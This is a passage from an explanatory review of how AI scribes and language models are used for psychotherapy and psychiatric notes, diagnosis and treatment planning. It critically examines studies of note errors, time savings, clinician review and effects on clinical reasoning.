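A therapist who reads a draft at the end of the day and asks herself whether it seems right is doing something much closer to the second task than the first. Unlike the raters, she was in the session, so she would probably notice an invented divorce at once. She is more likely to miss a plausible goal that nobody set or a mood that the client never showed.

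The marks out of 5 were also unreliable. Two raters' judgments of faithfulness agreed at 0.62 for the sentence check but only 0.18 for the marks, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because nearly all the marks were close to the top, which left little variation to agree about. The marks therefore do little to show that AI notes are more faithful, though they are good evidence that a general impression can miss errors that a line-by-line check finds.

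*TN-Eval* contradicts itself on whether the raters knew who had written each note. Its abstract describes a blind test and a later passage says raters were not told the source, but the discussion of the main results says that the sources "are revealed to the annotators", which could be a slip for "not revealed". If the raters did know, their preference for the AI notes might partly reflect their opinions of AI. The contrast between the two ways of scoring would be less affected, because the raters knew the same things in both.

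Shah and colleagues suggest that the models' fluent English swayed the raters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a similar idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Using language models to check the notes didn't work either. The researchers had three models rate faithfulness out of 5, and notes that did well in the careful human check tended to get slightly lower ratings from the models (correlations of −0.15 to −0.22). AlignScore, a program built to compare a text with its source, did better, with a correlation of 0.34, but that is still too weak to rely on for a single note.

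### Psychiatrists' notes rewritten for patients

A model can also introduce errors when it rewords a finished note rather than summarizing a transcript. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, rewrite 63 notes in plain and kind language for patients. The notes were written by 19 psychiatrists at a German hospital's outpatient clinics. The researchers instructed the model to include only information that the note stated explicitly.

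Psychiatrists compared each rewritten note with the original and sorted the errors into five types, two of which they divided further. Three of them then counted 134 errors in 20 of the notes, or 6.7 per note, although the rewritten notes averaged only about 120 words. The examples below come from the full set of 63.

| Error | Example | Errors in 20 notes | Notes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | The family doctor's vacation "may impact their ongoing care" | 55 | 19 |
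| Misread symptoms | A patient who sleeps but doesn't check the clock becomes one who feels she doesn't sleep | 15 | 9 |
| Altered sentence structure | An end to self-harm with paracetamol reads like stopping a prescribed drug | 15 | 11 |
| Misread psychiatric terms | "No suicidality" becomes no suicidal thoughts | 14 | 12 |
| Added emotion | A patient who "apologizes" becomes one who "expressed regret" | 13 | 7 |
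| Misread abbreviations | "n3", a package size, becomes three times a day | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong person | A patient's trouble setting boundaries becomes her father's | 10 | 8 |

The change to "no suicidality" is easy to miss. Psychiatrists use the term to cover intentions and behavior as well as thoughts, so the friendlier sentence rules out less than the original. The dosage error is more obviously dangerous, since a patient might follow it.

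These counts are rough because the three raters' agreement was 0.64, just below the usual minimum of 0.67, and some of the original notes were hard to follow. The line about sleep, translated from German, reads "sleeps [feels like it, doesn't look at the clock]", which a human reader could also misunderstand. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues say that their figures describe this sample and aren't estimates of how often such errors happen elsewhere.

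They found no omissions, whereas the Charité system left out far more than it invented. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A scribe has to shorten a long conversation, so it has to leave things out. Here the model made short notes 39% longer without having any new information, so it had to supply the extra words itself. A therapist who types three lines into a chatbot and asks for a full progress note is requesting the same kind of expansion.

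### Reports of invented abuse and suicidal thoughts

The most alarming examples from therapy are anecdotes. ClearHealthCosts, a US health news site, obtained a transcript of an internal forum for therapists on Alma, a platform that handles insurance and records for private practices. Several therapists complained about Note Assist, an AI tool that Alma offers and the Czech company Upheal supplies. One wrote that a note recorded past child sexual abuse and a medical condition that the client had never had. Another said a note described the client as a child abuser. A third reported that the tool kept adding substance abuse and suicidal thoughts to the notes of clients who had neither.

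Nobody outside the companies has compared these notes with recordings of the sessions. But Alma and Upheal acknowledged in a joint statement that one section of some notes had contained inaccuracies in early December 2024. They said the problem affected roughly 1% of all the notes Note Assist had produced since its launch, that they fixed it in under two business days, and that it had not happened again.

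That 1% is a share of all notes since launch, including those from months when the fault apparently didn't exist. During the days the fault was present, a therapist's chance of getting a false note must have been higher, perhaps much higher. The therapists on the forum caught these errors because they were glaring. Readers can't tell from their posts how many smaller errors went into clients' files.

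Errors also turn up in ordinary use, according to Frederic Reamer, a professor emeritus of social work who testifies as an expert in lawsuits against clinicians. He told ClearHealthCosts that the AI notes he had seen were quite good, with a small share of omissions and false statements. One therapist read the AI note from a session in which she was the client, and she and her clinician judged it 95% to 97% accurate. That figure is their impression, and it doesn't show whether the errors were minor, such as a misspelled name, or serious, such as a false history of abuse.

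A note can also be accurate but leave out the point of the session. In the opinion piece *The hidden risks of AI-generated progress notes in psychotherapy*, psychiatry professor Lazarus (2026) imagines a client who describes sitting in his car outside his mother's nursing home, unable to start the engine, wondering when he became the parent. An AI note might reduce this to "situational sadness related to family stressors" and a mention of supportive therapy. Lazarus also argues that therapists lose a chance to think about the session when they edit a note instead of writing one.

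His example is a stronger case against letting AI replace the therapist's own thinking than against the note. Many therapists would deliberately leave the scene in the car out of a progress note. It belongs in a psychotherapy note, if anywhere. Still, therapists may well want more detail than the tools give them. In a small 2026 study, *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists and physicians rated AI notes similarly overall, but the psychologists rated them lower for succinctness. The researchers think psychologists may care more about context that a short summary drops.

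### When an inference becomes a fabrication

All these error counts depend on a decision about what a note may add. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just tried an AI scribe with actors playing patients, for *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026). One psychiatrist had asked, "could you hear any voices", and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist liked being able to speak plainly and still get a professional note.

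Bokhari and colleagues point out that the same phrase is risky because it implies that the clinician assessed the symptom, and a tool could write it when the clinician had asked something different or hadn't asked at all. Most psychiatrists would accept the phrase if the clinician had asked about voices, even though the clinical term is a little wider and includes hallucinated music or footsteps. They would not accept it if nobody had mentioned voices in the session, but the note would look identical in both cases.

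A strict checker would flag both. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that such checking exaggerates the problem. They work at Augnito, which sells AI documentation tools. They had a language model judge AI notes on 100 medical consultations, none described as psychotherapy. When they told it to flag anything the transcript didn't explicitly state, it flagged 35.2% of the claims in an average note. After they told it to accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it reference material on diseases and drugs, it flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators marked.

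They sort claims into five levels:

| Level | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | The patient mentions a headache, and the note says headache | Supported |
| Paraphrase or equivalent name | "Pain after every meal" becomes postprandial pain | Supported |
| Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacids become a likely ulcer | Supported |
| Speculation | A patient with no family history of diabetes gets one in the note | Fabricated |
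| Contradiction | A patient who denies drinking gets an alcohol-related diagnosis | Fabricated |

They are clearly right about paraphrase. A checker shouldn't mark "lisinopril" as an error because the patient used its brand name, Zestril. But the rest of their case is weaker. Similar averages don't show that the model and the humans flagged the same claims. The looser rules also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral because guidelines recommend it, though the doctor had never mentioned one. In therapy, the same rule could allow a note to list a suicide safety plan for next week when the therapist had decided on something else.

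Their own sample note contains an error of this kind. It records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, but in the printed transcript the patient says only that he smoked for about fifteen years. Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs smoked per day, so the figure would be correct if he smoked a pack a day, but nobody asked him how much he smoked.

Inference is riskier in therapy than in the medical examples. A doctor who suspects an ulcer can order a test, and the result will correct a bad guess in the note. No such test can check the view that a client is avoiding grief, and readers of the note will assume that view is the therapist's own. A sensible rule would let the model translate what people said but require support in the session for anything the clinician supposedly asked, observed, did or decided. Under that rule, most of the unsupported sentences in the Objective and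 Plan sections of *TN-Eval* would still count as errors. A therapist could legitimately write down a plan she never said aloud, but the model could not have known it.

### Audits of newer tools in general medicine

The newest tests cover general medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and got 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then reviewed each possible serious error, with instructions to dismiss it if they reasonably could, and a third settled disagreements. At least one serious error remained after this review in 31.3% of the notes.

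Some results resemble *TN-Eval*'s findings on much older models. In notes on telephone consultations, two of the three products recorded physical examinations. During one call, the clinician said an examination wasn't possible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Other notes recorded symptoms as absent when nobody had asked about them. Therapists who work by phone have reason to check the Objective section with particular care.

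The tools also invented identifying details. One note described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman", and another used "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, for a patient whose name was inaudible. Access to patient records would have prevented many of these errors, but none of the products had it. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

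Fox and colleagues also measured how much the review rules affected the error count by having the same model judge 1,295 of the possible errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction to dismiss anything defensible and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A vendor's advertised error rate therefore means very little unless the vendor also explains what it counted as an error.

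The 31.3% is probably low by most clinicians' standards. A physician on the research team checked a sample and upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, but also judged all nine dismissed errors to be real. An outside clinician upheld all 12 confirmed errors and also judged all four dismissed ones to be real. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may simply tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error.

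A model known for solving hard problems won't necessarily write better or more careful notes. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, compared three models on 326 medical conversations, most of them synthetic, with and without the setting that makes a model reason at length before it answers. With reasoning on, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a combined measure of similarity to a reference note fell from 0.515 to 0.454, and two AI judges also rated its notes lower. The other two models changed much less. No clinician rated these notes, and the scores partly depend on how closely the wording matches the reference, so a good note in a different style would lose points.

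### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Vendors and researchers usually answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews every draft. The clearest test of whether such review catches errors used messages to patients instead of notes. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to fix it adequately. Only one physician sent no errors, according to Medical Economics.

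These physicians were working with fictitious patients and had no conversation to remember. A therapist who reviews a note an hour after the session should do better, though she may do less well if she has a week of drafts to review on a Friday evening.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small study, had a more encouraging result. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also had six omissions, most of them probably minor, since the same physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote those notes by hand. One fabrication is too few to estimate how often physicians catch them in review.

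In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe in their everyday work for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of their own draft notes. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts. According to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026), 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors, and physicians signed nearly 15% without edits, though some of those may not have needed any. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so this method can't show how many they missed.

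*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of health professionals who use AI for documentation, found that respondents said they verified an average of 70% of what it drafted, although most had seen it make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and those who had met errors tended to check more. They may have skimmed the safe passages and concentrated on the risky ones, which would be reasonable if they could tell them apart. Of the 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes in the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% corrected nearly all their notes and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

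Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, because a reader has nothing on the page to question. A therapist who reads that her client has a history of abuse will notice if it is false. If the note leaves out that the client mentioned giving away her dog, the therapist has to remember it unprompted. The scribe in Bokhari and colleagues' study partly addressed this by labelling as "not done" the parts of the assessment that the psychiatrist hadn't covered. One psychiatrist learned from the draft that he or she had never asked about the patient's forensic history. The label also gives the model something true to write in an empty field. But it works only for subjects that the template lists, so it wouldn't reveal that the note had left out the dog.

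## Effects on time, caseload and clients' symptoms

A therapist may put up with correcting an AI scribe's drafts if the tool still lets her finish work earlier or listen better. Clinicians who try these tools mostly say they like them. But few researchers have measured how long the paperwork takes, and fewer have checked whether clients get better. Companies with a stake in the results paid for or helped run much of the research.

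### Smart Notes at Talkspace

The largest of these studies covers Smart Notes, Talkspace's note-drafting tool. McCrudden and colleagues, who all work for Talkspace and had no outside funding, followed the tool for about a year from its launch in April 2024. In that time, 1,528 therapists (162 full-time and 1,366 hourly contractors) submitted 286,911 notes that it had drafted.

The therapist and the client both had to agree to use the note-writing tool. After an individual session by video, audio or text message, the therapist could request a draft note. Software removed identifying details, and an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers wrote the draft from the session text and the treatment plan. The therapist had to make at least one edit before submitting the note, and the system prompted her if she hadn't.

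After Smart Notes fully launched in June 2024, 94% of full-time therapists and 72% of contractors used it in an average week, though they still wrote 28% and 38% of their progress notes, respectively, without it.

Therapists could give each note a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after submitting it. About 98% of the 30,519 ratings were positive, but therapists rated only about one in ten of the 286,911 notes. The paper gives the share as 6.5%, based on a total of 466,139 Smart Notes, but doesn't explain why the two totals differ. Of the 562 negative ratings, 275 were for inaccuracy and 232 for needing too many edits. Therapists could also write comments in quarterly surveys. Of the 115 who mentioned Smart Notes, 57 wanted the company to extend it, for example to couples therapy, and 8 said it saved time.

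To look at productivity, the researchers compared October 2024 to March 2025 with the same months a year earlier, before Smart Notes existed.

| Weekly average | Full-time, before | Full-time, after | Contractors, before | Contractors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 15.5 | 16.5 | 3.91 | 4.06 |
| Clients | 18.0 | 19.4 | 5.48 | 5.91 |
| Recorded hours | 18.2 | 18.6 | 4.11 | 4.11 |

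The increases in sessions and clients were statistically significant, but the change in hours was not. McCrudden and colleagues suggest that this fits earlier research in which less paperwork freed time for clients. But their "working hours" consisted of calls, messages and, for full-time staff, vacation. The platform couldn't measure time spent on notes, so the hours in the table would be the same whether Smart Notes made note-writing faster or slower.

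The study also can't show that Smart Notes caused the extra sessions, because it compared the same therapists a year apart with no control group. The sample included only therapists who stayed throughout, and they may have been building up their caseloads anyway. Talkspace may also have had more clients to assign, or changed the platform in other ways. McCrudden and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and write that their analysis of earlier years supports such explanations. At least 332 of the 1,698 contractors in the comparison never submitted a Smart Note, but the paper doesn't report whether their caseloads grew too.

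Talkspace benefits if its therapists see more clients and its tools look effective, and its own staff chose the study's measures. This isn't evidence that the figures are false, but it is a reason for an outside team to repeat the study with a control group and to measure clients' symptoms, which this study didn't do.

### Good drafts or light checking

McCrudden and colleagues also measured how closely each signed note matched its draft. The average was 93%, which they take as a sign that therapists didn't need to make many edits. They used the Dice-Sørensen coefficient:

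Similarity = 2 × matching text ÷ (length of the draft + length of the signed note)

If the software compares words, a 200-word note with 14 words replaced scores 93% for similarity. Like the word error rate, the formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose a draft says that a client "denied suicidal thoughts" when she had described some. If the therapist changes "denied" to "reported", the note scores 99.5%, the same as if a colleague had swapped one harmless adjective to satisfy the system.

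High similarity could therefore mean that the drafts were good or that therapists barely checked them. The therapists had been in the sessions and could have written the notes themselves, as they often did, which supports the first explanation. But Talkspace made editing compulsory because it worried that therapists would passively accept drafts, and one small change is enough to meet the rule. Raters in *TN-Eval* also scored notes as highly faithful even though they had found many unsupported sentences in them.

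The similarity score is harder to interpret because Talkspace's staff kept revising the model's instructions until average similarity stayed above 90%. This favors drafts that therapists leave unchanged, and a therapist may leave a sentence unchanged because it is accurate or because it is too vague to be wrong, such as "Client discussed stressors at work."

Comparing a sample of signed notes with the sessions would show how many errors remained. Talkspace keeps the session text in encrypted storage, but the researchers didn't access it. Five of the company's clinicians had assessed the tool during development, using a rubric that covered diagnosis, risk and treatment goals, but the paper doesn't report their scores. Without a comparison of notes and sessions, the 93% figure is good evidence that therapists found the drafts acceptable but weak evidence that the notes were accurate.

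### The Eleos trial

*Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial that measured symptoms. The trial enrolled 47 adults who were starting cognitive behavioral therapy for depression or anxiety at a community clinic in Missouri. The researchers, who included staff of Eleos Health, randomly assigned 23 adults to therapists who used the company's platform and 24 to therapists who worked as usual.

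Over two months, clients in the Eleos group attended an average of 5.24 sessions, while those in the comparison group attended 3.14. The Eleos group's average score on a standard depression questionnaire fell by 34%, from 9.10 to 6.00, and the comparison group's fell by 20%, from 8.38 to 6.70. Anxiety scores fell by 29% in the Eleos group and 8% in the comparison group.

The paper's abstract calls these outcomes superior, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant for depression or anxiety. Only 16 clients in each group provided outcome scores. The "large effect" in the abstract describes the change within the Eleos group alone, and that estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with no change. The results table also lists identical one-month figures for depression and anxiety in the comparison group, which looks like a copying error.

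The attendance gap is harder to attribute to chance. However, the clients were assigned at random but the therapists chose their group, with six picking Eleos and eight picking usual care. The two groups of therapists had similar training and experience, but those who volunteer for a tool that analyzes their sessions may differ in other ways, such as how well they keep clients coming back. With so few therapists, one or two could have produced much of the gap.

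Therapists using Eleos submitted their notes an average of 14 hours after the session, compared with 69 hours for therapists who didn't use it. Prompt notes help a colleague who has to take over in a crisis. But earlier submission doesn't necessarily mean the notes took less time to write, since a therapist could spend the same 20 minutes on a note whether they wrote it on Monday or Thursday.

Even if the clients did benefit, the notes may not be the reason. Eleos also showed therapists which techniques they had used and how much each person talked, and it graphed clients' questionnaire scores. One therapist said it had made them "more aware of my use of CBT". Clients who attend more sessions may also improve more, whatever software their therapist uses. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't isolate the effect of the draft notes.

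### Time spent on paperwork

For *Evaluating artificial intelligence ambient voice technology as a documentation assistant in psychiatry* (Stanton, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a child and adolescent mental health clinic in London recorded how long their paperwork took, first without an AI scribe and then with one called Anathem. The median time for the progress note, the letter to the family doctor and any referrals fell from 27 minutes per appointment to 10. The clinic's National Health Service trust paid for the licenses. Stanton took a part-time job with Anathem's maker about a year after the pilot began.

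The saving is large, but the clinicians timed themselves and returned time sheets for only about half of the appointments where they used the scribe. If they tended to skip the sheet after a draft that needed a lot of fixing, the true saving was smaller. One clinician accounted for 38% of all uses. Most of the appointments were ADHD medication reviews or general medical reviews, which the researchers chose partly because they follow a standard format, and therapy sessions are less predictable. The software also couldn't count edits, so the pilot doesn't show how carefully the clinicians checked the drafts in those ten minutes.

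Randomized trials in general medicine point to smaller time savings. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual routine, according to HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, reports that physicians in a trial at an academic center, apparently the same one, spent about 9.5% less time on notes. They also had to correct some clinically significant errors.

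For a therapist who sees six clients a day and spends 15 minutes on each note, a 9.5% saving is about nine minutes a day. Mental health notes and letters are often long, so therapists may save more time than physicians do. But volunteers who time themselves in a short pilot are likely to overestimate the time saved, whereas the trial had a control group.

### Attention during the session

Besides any time saved, AI scribes may help clinicians notice more and listen better by freeing them from typing. Nawaz, Bokhari and Usman (2025) tried to measure this in the simulation with actors in Dubai, where the eight psychiatrists first typed their own notes and then used the scribe. Lyrebird Health, which sells an AI scribe, funded the research, according to its *Perspectives on ambient AI, from a Mohammed Bin Rashid University study* (2026).

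The notes scored better with the scribe, 22.88 against 14.38 on a scale designed for medical letters, and seven of the eight psychiatrists agreed that it reduced their mental effort. The drop in workload is harder to judge. The total on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 461.3 to 25.0, but the three component scores in the study's abstract fell by only 30 to 50 points each, which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop in the total.

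Bokhari and colleagues held focus groups afterward. One actor, who had played a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, described picking at a dress as part of the role. A psychiatrist using the scribe noticed at once, but the actor "had to pick a lot more" with a psychiatrist who was typing. Another actor felt more attentive when the doctor wasn't making notes. One psychiatrist used the extra attention to ask about past trauma.

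But the interviews with the scribe always came second. By then the psychiatrists had warmed up and knew the kind of case to expect, which could also explain why they spotted the picking sooner. One psychiatrist felt no difference in empathy. Another might prefer the traditional method when rested and use the scribe when work piled up. Lyrebird Health itself reasonably treats the focus-group findings as hypotheses.

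For *AI-Powered Documentation in Mental Health* (2026), Lerhman, Matthews and Goldkind interviewed 17 licensed therapists who had used the same AI note platform. The therapists described being more present in sessions and less stressed by paperwork, and many found the notes clearer and more professional than their own. Some compared the platform's comments on their work to a supervisor's. They also worried about confidentiality, and some had seen the software attribute words to the wrong speaker. The published abstract names neither the platform nor a funder. In the Norwegian study *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 71% of 31 physicians and psychologists agreed that an AI scribe had made them more attentive. The researchers were from the research institute SINTEF and the company that runs the clinics.

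These are the impressions of people who had chosen to use a scribe, but they are believable for clinicians who would otherwise type while the client talks. Many therapists already write their notes after the session, so a scribe would free much less of their attention. Some may even become slightly less attentive if they start wondering whether the recording is still running.

### More symptoms recorded, fewer diagnoses

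Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, found no sign that doctors dealt with more mental health problems when they used an AI scribe. The scribes might have had this effect by freeing doctors' attention and capturing more of the conversation. The researchers, from Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard, studied 20,302 annual checkups at two Massachusetts health systems. They compared visits with an AI scribe, a human scribe or neither, matching patients on age, sex, race and history of depression.

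GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas. Notes written with an AI scribe scored highest in all six. In the area that covers fear, sadness and similar feelings, they averaged 2.05, compared with 1.57 for notes written without a scribe in the same period. The AI-scribe notes were also about 70% longer, but length can't be the whole explanation, because notes by human scribes were longer still and scored lower.

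Doctors were less likely to diagnose depression, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient to mental health care when they used an AI scribe. They did at least one of these at 14% of visits with a scribe and 17% of visits without one during the same period.

| Visits, out of about 5,075 in each group | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression diagnosis recorded | 447 | 587 | 604 |
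| Antidepressant prescribed | 275 | 313 | 317 |
| Mental health referral | 151 | 133 | 150 |
| Any of the three | 708 | 843 | 855 |

Nearly all of the gap came from recorded diagnoses. Referrals were about the same, and the small difference in prescriptions could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that doctors coded depression less often than that patients missed treatment. Some of the gap existed before the visits. Despite the matching, 17% of patients in the AI group had a depression diagnosis from the previous two years, compared with 20% in the other groups from the same period. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of a diagnosis, prescription or referral were still 17% lower with an AI scribe than without a scribe.

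Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, much as pilots lost some skill after autopilot arrived. Alternatively, typing a note may remind a doctor to enter a diagnosis, and she may lose that reminder when she receives a finished draft. The researchers had no data on individual doctors, and those who adopted AI scribes early may already have practiced differently. A therapist usually knows why her client has come, so she is unlikely to miss depression in the same way. But she could still have a fuller record of a client's worsening sleep without thinking any harder about it.

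### Writing the note as part of thinking

The primary care result fits an argument that many therapists make from experience. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, argue that a psychiatrist writing a note is often still working out what is wrong. To write an assessment, she has to decide which details matter and how they fit together, and she may find that they don't. If the software drafts the note first, she checks its account for errors instead, which is easier and may lead her to a different assessment.

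In one hypothetical case, a patient describes mood swings, and an AI scribe might reasonably suggest bipolar disorder from the transcript. A psychiatrist who has known the patient for years might instead see a long-standing difficulty with regulating emotion, or the effects of drug use. She can still reach that view after reading the draft, but she first has to find reasons to reject bipolar disorder.

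In another example, a patient with worsening depression moves noticeably slowly but answers coherently. The scribe processes only the words spoken, so it records normal movement and then drafts a plan suited to milder depression. Each error makes the other look correct. A psychiatrist who wrote down what she saw before opening the draft would be more likely to notice them.

The evidence for this is indirect. Roth and Ayers cite research on how medical students and residents think through writing, and on how people check automated advice. They describe their conclusion as an inference that nobody has tested in psychiatric notes written with AI. Some clinicians share the concern, including Lazarus and one participant in the London pilot, who asked whether relying on the scribe would erode the skill of writing formulations. The risk is probably greatest for trainees, who have not yet learned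 that skill.

The main reply is that the clinician's attention matters too. Roth and Ayers accept that a psychiatrist who is fully present may learn more, and that being present can itself help the patient. A clinician who types throughout the session may write a thoughtful note about something she only half observed. Much note-writing also involves little thought. In the Eleos trial's usual-care group, therapists submitted their notes nearly three days after the session on average. A therapist who writes up a week of notes from memory is unlikely to learn much about her clients by doing so.

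The two arguments concern different parts of the day, so a therapist doesn't have to choose between them. She can let the scribe record what the client said and write the assessment herself. Roth and Ayers advise clinicians to note their observations and form their own impression before they read the draft. Cooper and Gavazzi, reporting for a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, advise psychologists to reason independently before consulting a model whenever they can. This takes up some of the time the scribe saved. A couple of lines may be enough for a routine session, but the full assessment is worth writing without the scribe when a client is new or getting worse.

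### Rest or a larger caseload

A therapist who saves time on notes can finish earlier, spend longer thinking about her clients, or see more of them, though her employer may decide for her. Some therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, have described pressure to use a scribe. McCrudden and colleagues present extra sessions as a way to increase access to care. Stanton and colleagues describe saved time as spare capacity for a health service with long waiting lists, although they couldn't measure whether clinicians saw more patients.

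Figures from general medicine suggest that extra visits take up only part of the time scribes save. According to the review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a study at several sites found that scribes saved clinicians 13.4 minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and that clinicians saw about one extra patient every two weeks. At that rate, a clinician with 32 hours of appointments a week would save about 54 minutes. If the extra visit lasted 30 minutes, it would use an average of 15 minutes a week, plus some time for paperwork. The study doesn't show how clinicians used the remaining time, though they may have spent it on other administrative work.

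Scribes seem to make physicians less tired. The same review reports that both scribes in a randomized trial improved physicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire. In another randomized trial, which Consultant360 summarizes, exhaustion fell but professional fulfillment did not rise significantly. The Talkspace study did not measure therapists' fatigue directly. Therapists who used Smart Notes were no more likely to recommend the company to a colleague than those who didn't, but that question is a poor measure of fatigue.

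These findings may not apply to therapists whose employers fill the saved time with more sessions. Saving nine minutes a day frees about 45 minutes a week, which is nearly enough for another session. That session may matter a great deal to a client on a waiting list, but the therapist would spend the time listening to someone in distress instead of doing paperwork, and would have another draft to check afterward.

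## Diagnosis, case formulation and treatment planning

Besides using AI to write notes on past sessions, therapists ask language models what might be wrong with a client and how to treat it. Treatment planning was the most common use of AI in Blease and colleagues' international survey. A therapist can check a note against her memory of the session, but she has no comparable way to check whether a plan is right. Illinois law requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces, so it matters which errors a reviewer can catch.

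### From a client's history to a plan

The clinician first takes a history and compares the client's symptoms with the criteria for recognized disorders. From the diagnosis, she can see which treatments have helped other people with the same condition. A case formulation is meant to explain why this particular client became ill when she did and why she hasn't recovered, which a diagnosis doesn't do. *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation* defines a case formulation as a hypothesis that the therapist and client develop together.

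The 4P model is a common framework for case formulation. As Dai, Han and Xu (2026) explain in *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors*, predisposing factors made the client vulnerable, precipitating factors triggered the problem, perpetuating factors keep it going, and protective factors stop it from getting worse. The treatment plan then sets goals, chooses interventions that might change the perpetuating factors, and names measures to check whether those factors have changed.

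Nadia, an invented client, is a 38-year-old nurse. She has felt low and slept badly for four months, has stopped seeing friends and feels she is letting her patients down. These problems began after she gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug, though the patient was not harmed. As a child she looked after her younger brothers while her mother was ill. Her therapist types this into a chatbot, leaving out Nadia's name, and asks for a diagnosis, a formulation and a treatment plan.

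The model might suggest a depressive episode, with an adjustment disorder as an alternative, and recommend asking about alcohol, thyroid disease and past periods of unusually high energy. The last question matters because such periods could mean bipolar disorder, which needs different treatment. But if the model also writes "no history of mania", it has recorded an answer that Nadia never gave. The therapist has to ask her about mania and suicidal thoughts, neither of which the summary mentions.

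In the formulation, the model could write that caring for her brothers taught Nadia never to fail anyone, that the dosing error therefore hit her hard, and that avoiding her friends keeps her depressed. A tired therapist might have missed that connection. But the only evidence for it is that Nadia looked after her brothers, and she may have enjoyed doing so. Suppose the therapist also forgot to type that Nadia moved to night shifts after the error. The night shifts would partly explain why she sleeps badly and doesn't see her friends, without any reference to her childhood, but the model couldn't include them.

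The insurer wants measurable goals, and Nadia has said only that she wants to feel like herself again. The model can quickly do the tedious work of turning this into goals. It might suggest lowering her score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, from 16 to below 10 within 12 weeks, and spending one evening a week with a friend. The therapist must check that Nadia scored 16 and ask whether these are her goals, since she may care more about finishing a shift without checking every dose five times.

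Discussing goals with the client is worthwhile even when the insurer would accept the model's draft. *The Smart Therapy Model* cites meta-analyses in which agreement on goals was among the most robust predictors of how well therapy works. *Working with goals in youth mental health and substance use service* reviewed 53 publications, of which 35 recommended measurable goals and 11 recommended setting only one to three, far fewer than the ten a model can easily produce.

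If Nadia is no better after two months, her therapist might ask the model for a second opinion. It could list possibilities the therapist hasn't considered, such as that Nadia is drinking heavily or has unspoken doubts about the therapy. But the model works from the therapist's account, including anything she has misunderstood. She will probably get a more independent answer if she describes the facts and leaves out her own diagnosis.

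### How well models diagnose

Researchers first tested models on vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, GPT-3.5 performed exceptionally well on 100 psychiatric vignettes, and GPT-4 did well on a set of 20.

Real cases were much harder. *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models the case information of 300 psychiatric patients from three Chinese medical centers and asked for a diagnosis from a list of 77 categories. The models' average accuracy was 49%, and the best, GPT-4, reached 56%. Misjudged symptoms caused 64% of the errors. For example, models missed signs of psychosis or confused the depressive and manic symptoms of bipolar disorder. Average accuracy was no better (48%) in a related task that used only 26 broader categories instead of exact subtypes.

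These models are now old. A committee of experts also decided which answers were correct, and psychiatrists often disagree about diagnoses. Bandara and colleagues cite studies in which agreement between clinicians was as low as 0.2 to 0.4 (1 is perfect agreement) for several disorders. Another committee might have accepted some of the answers that were counted as errors.

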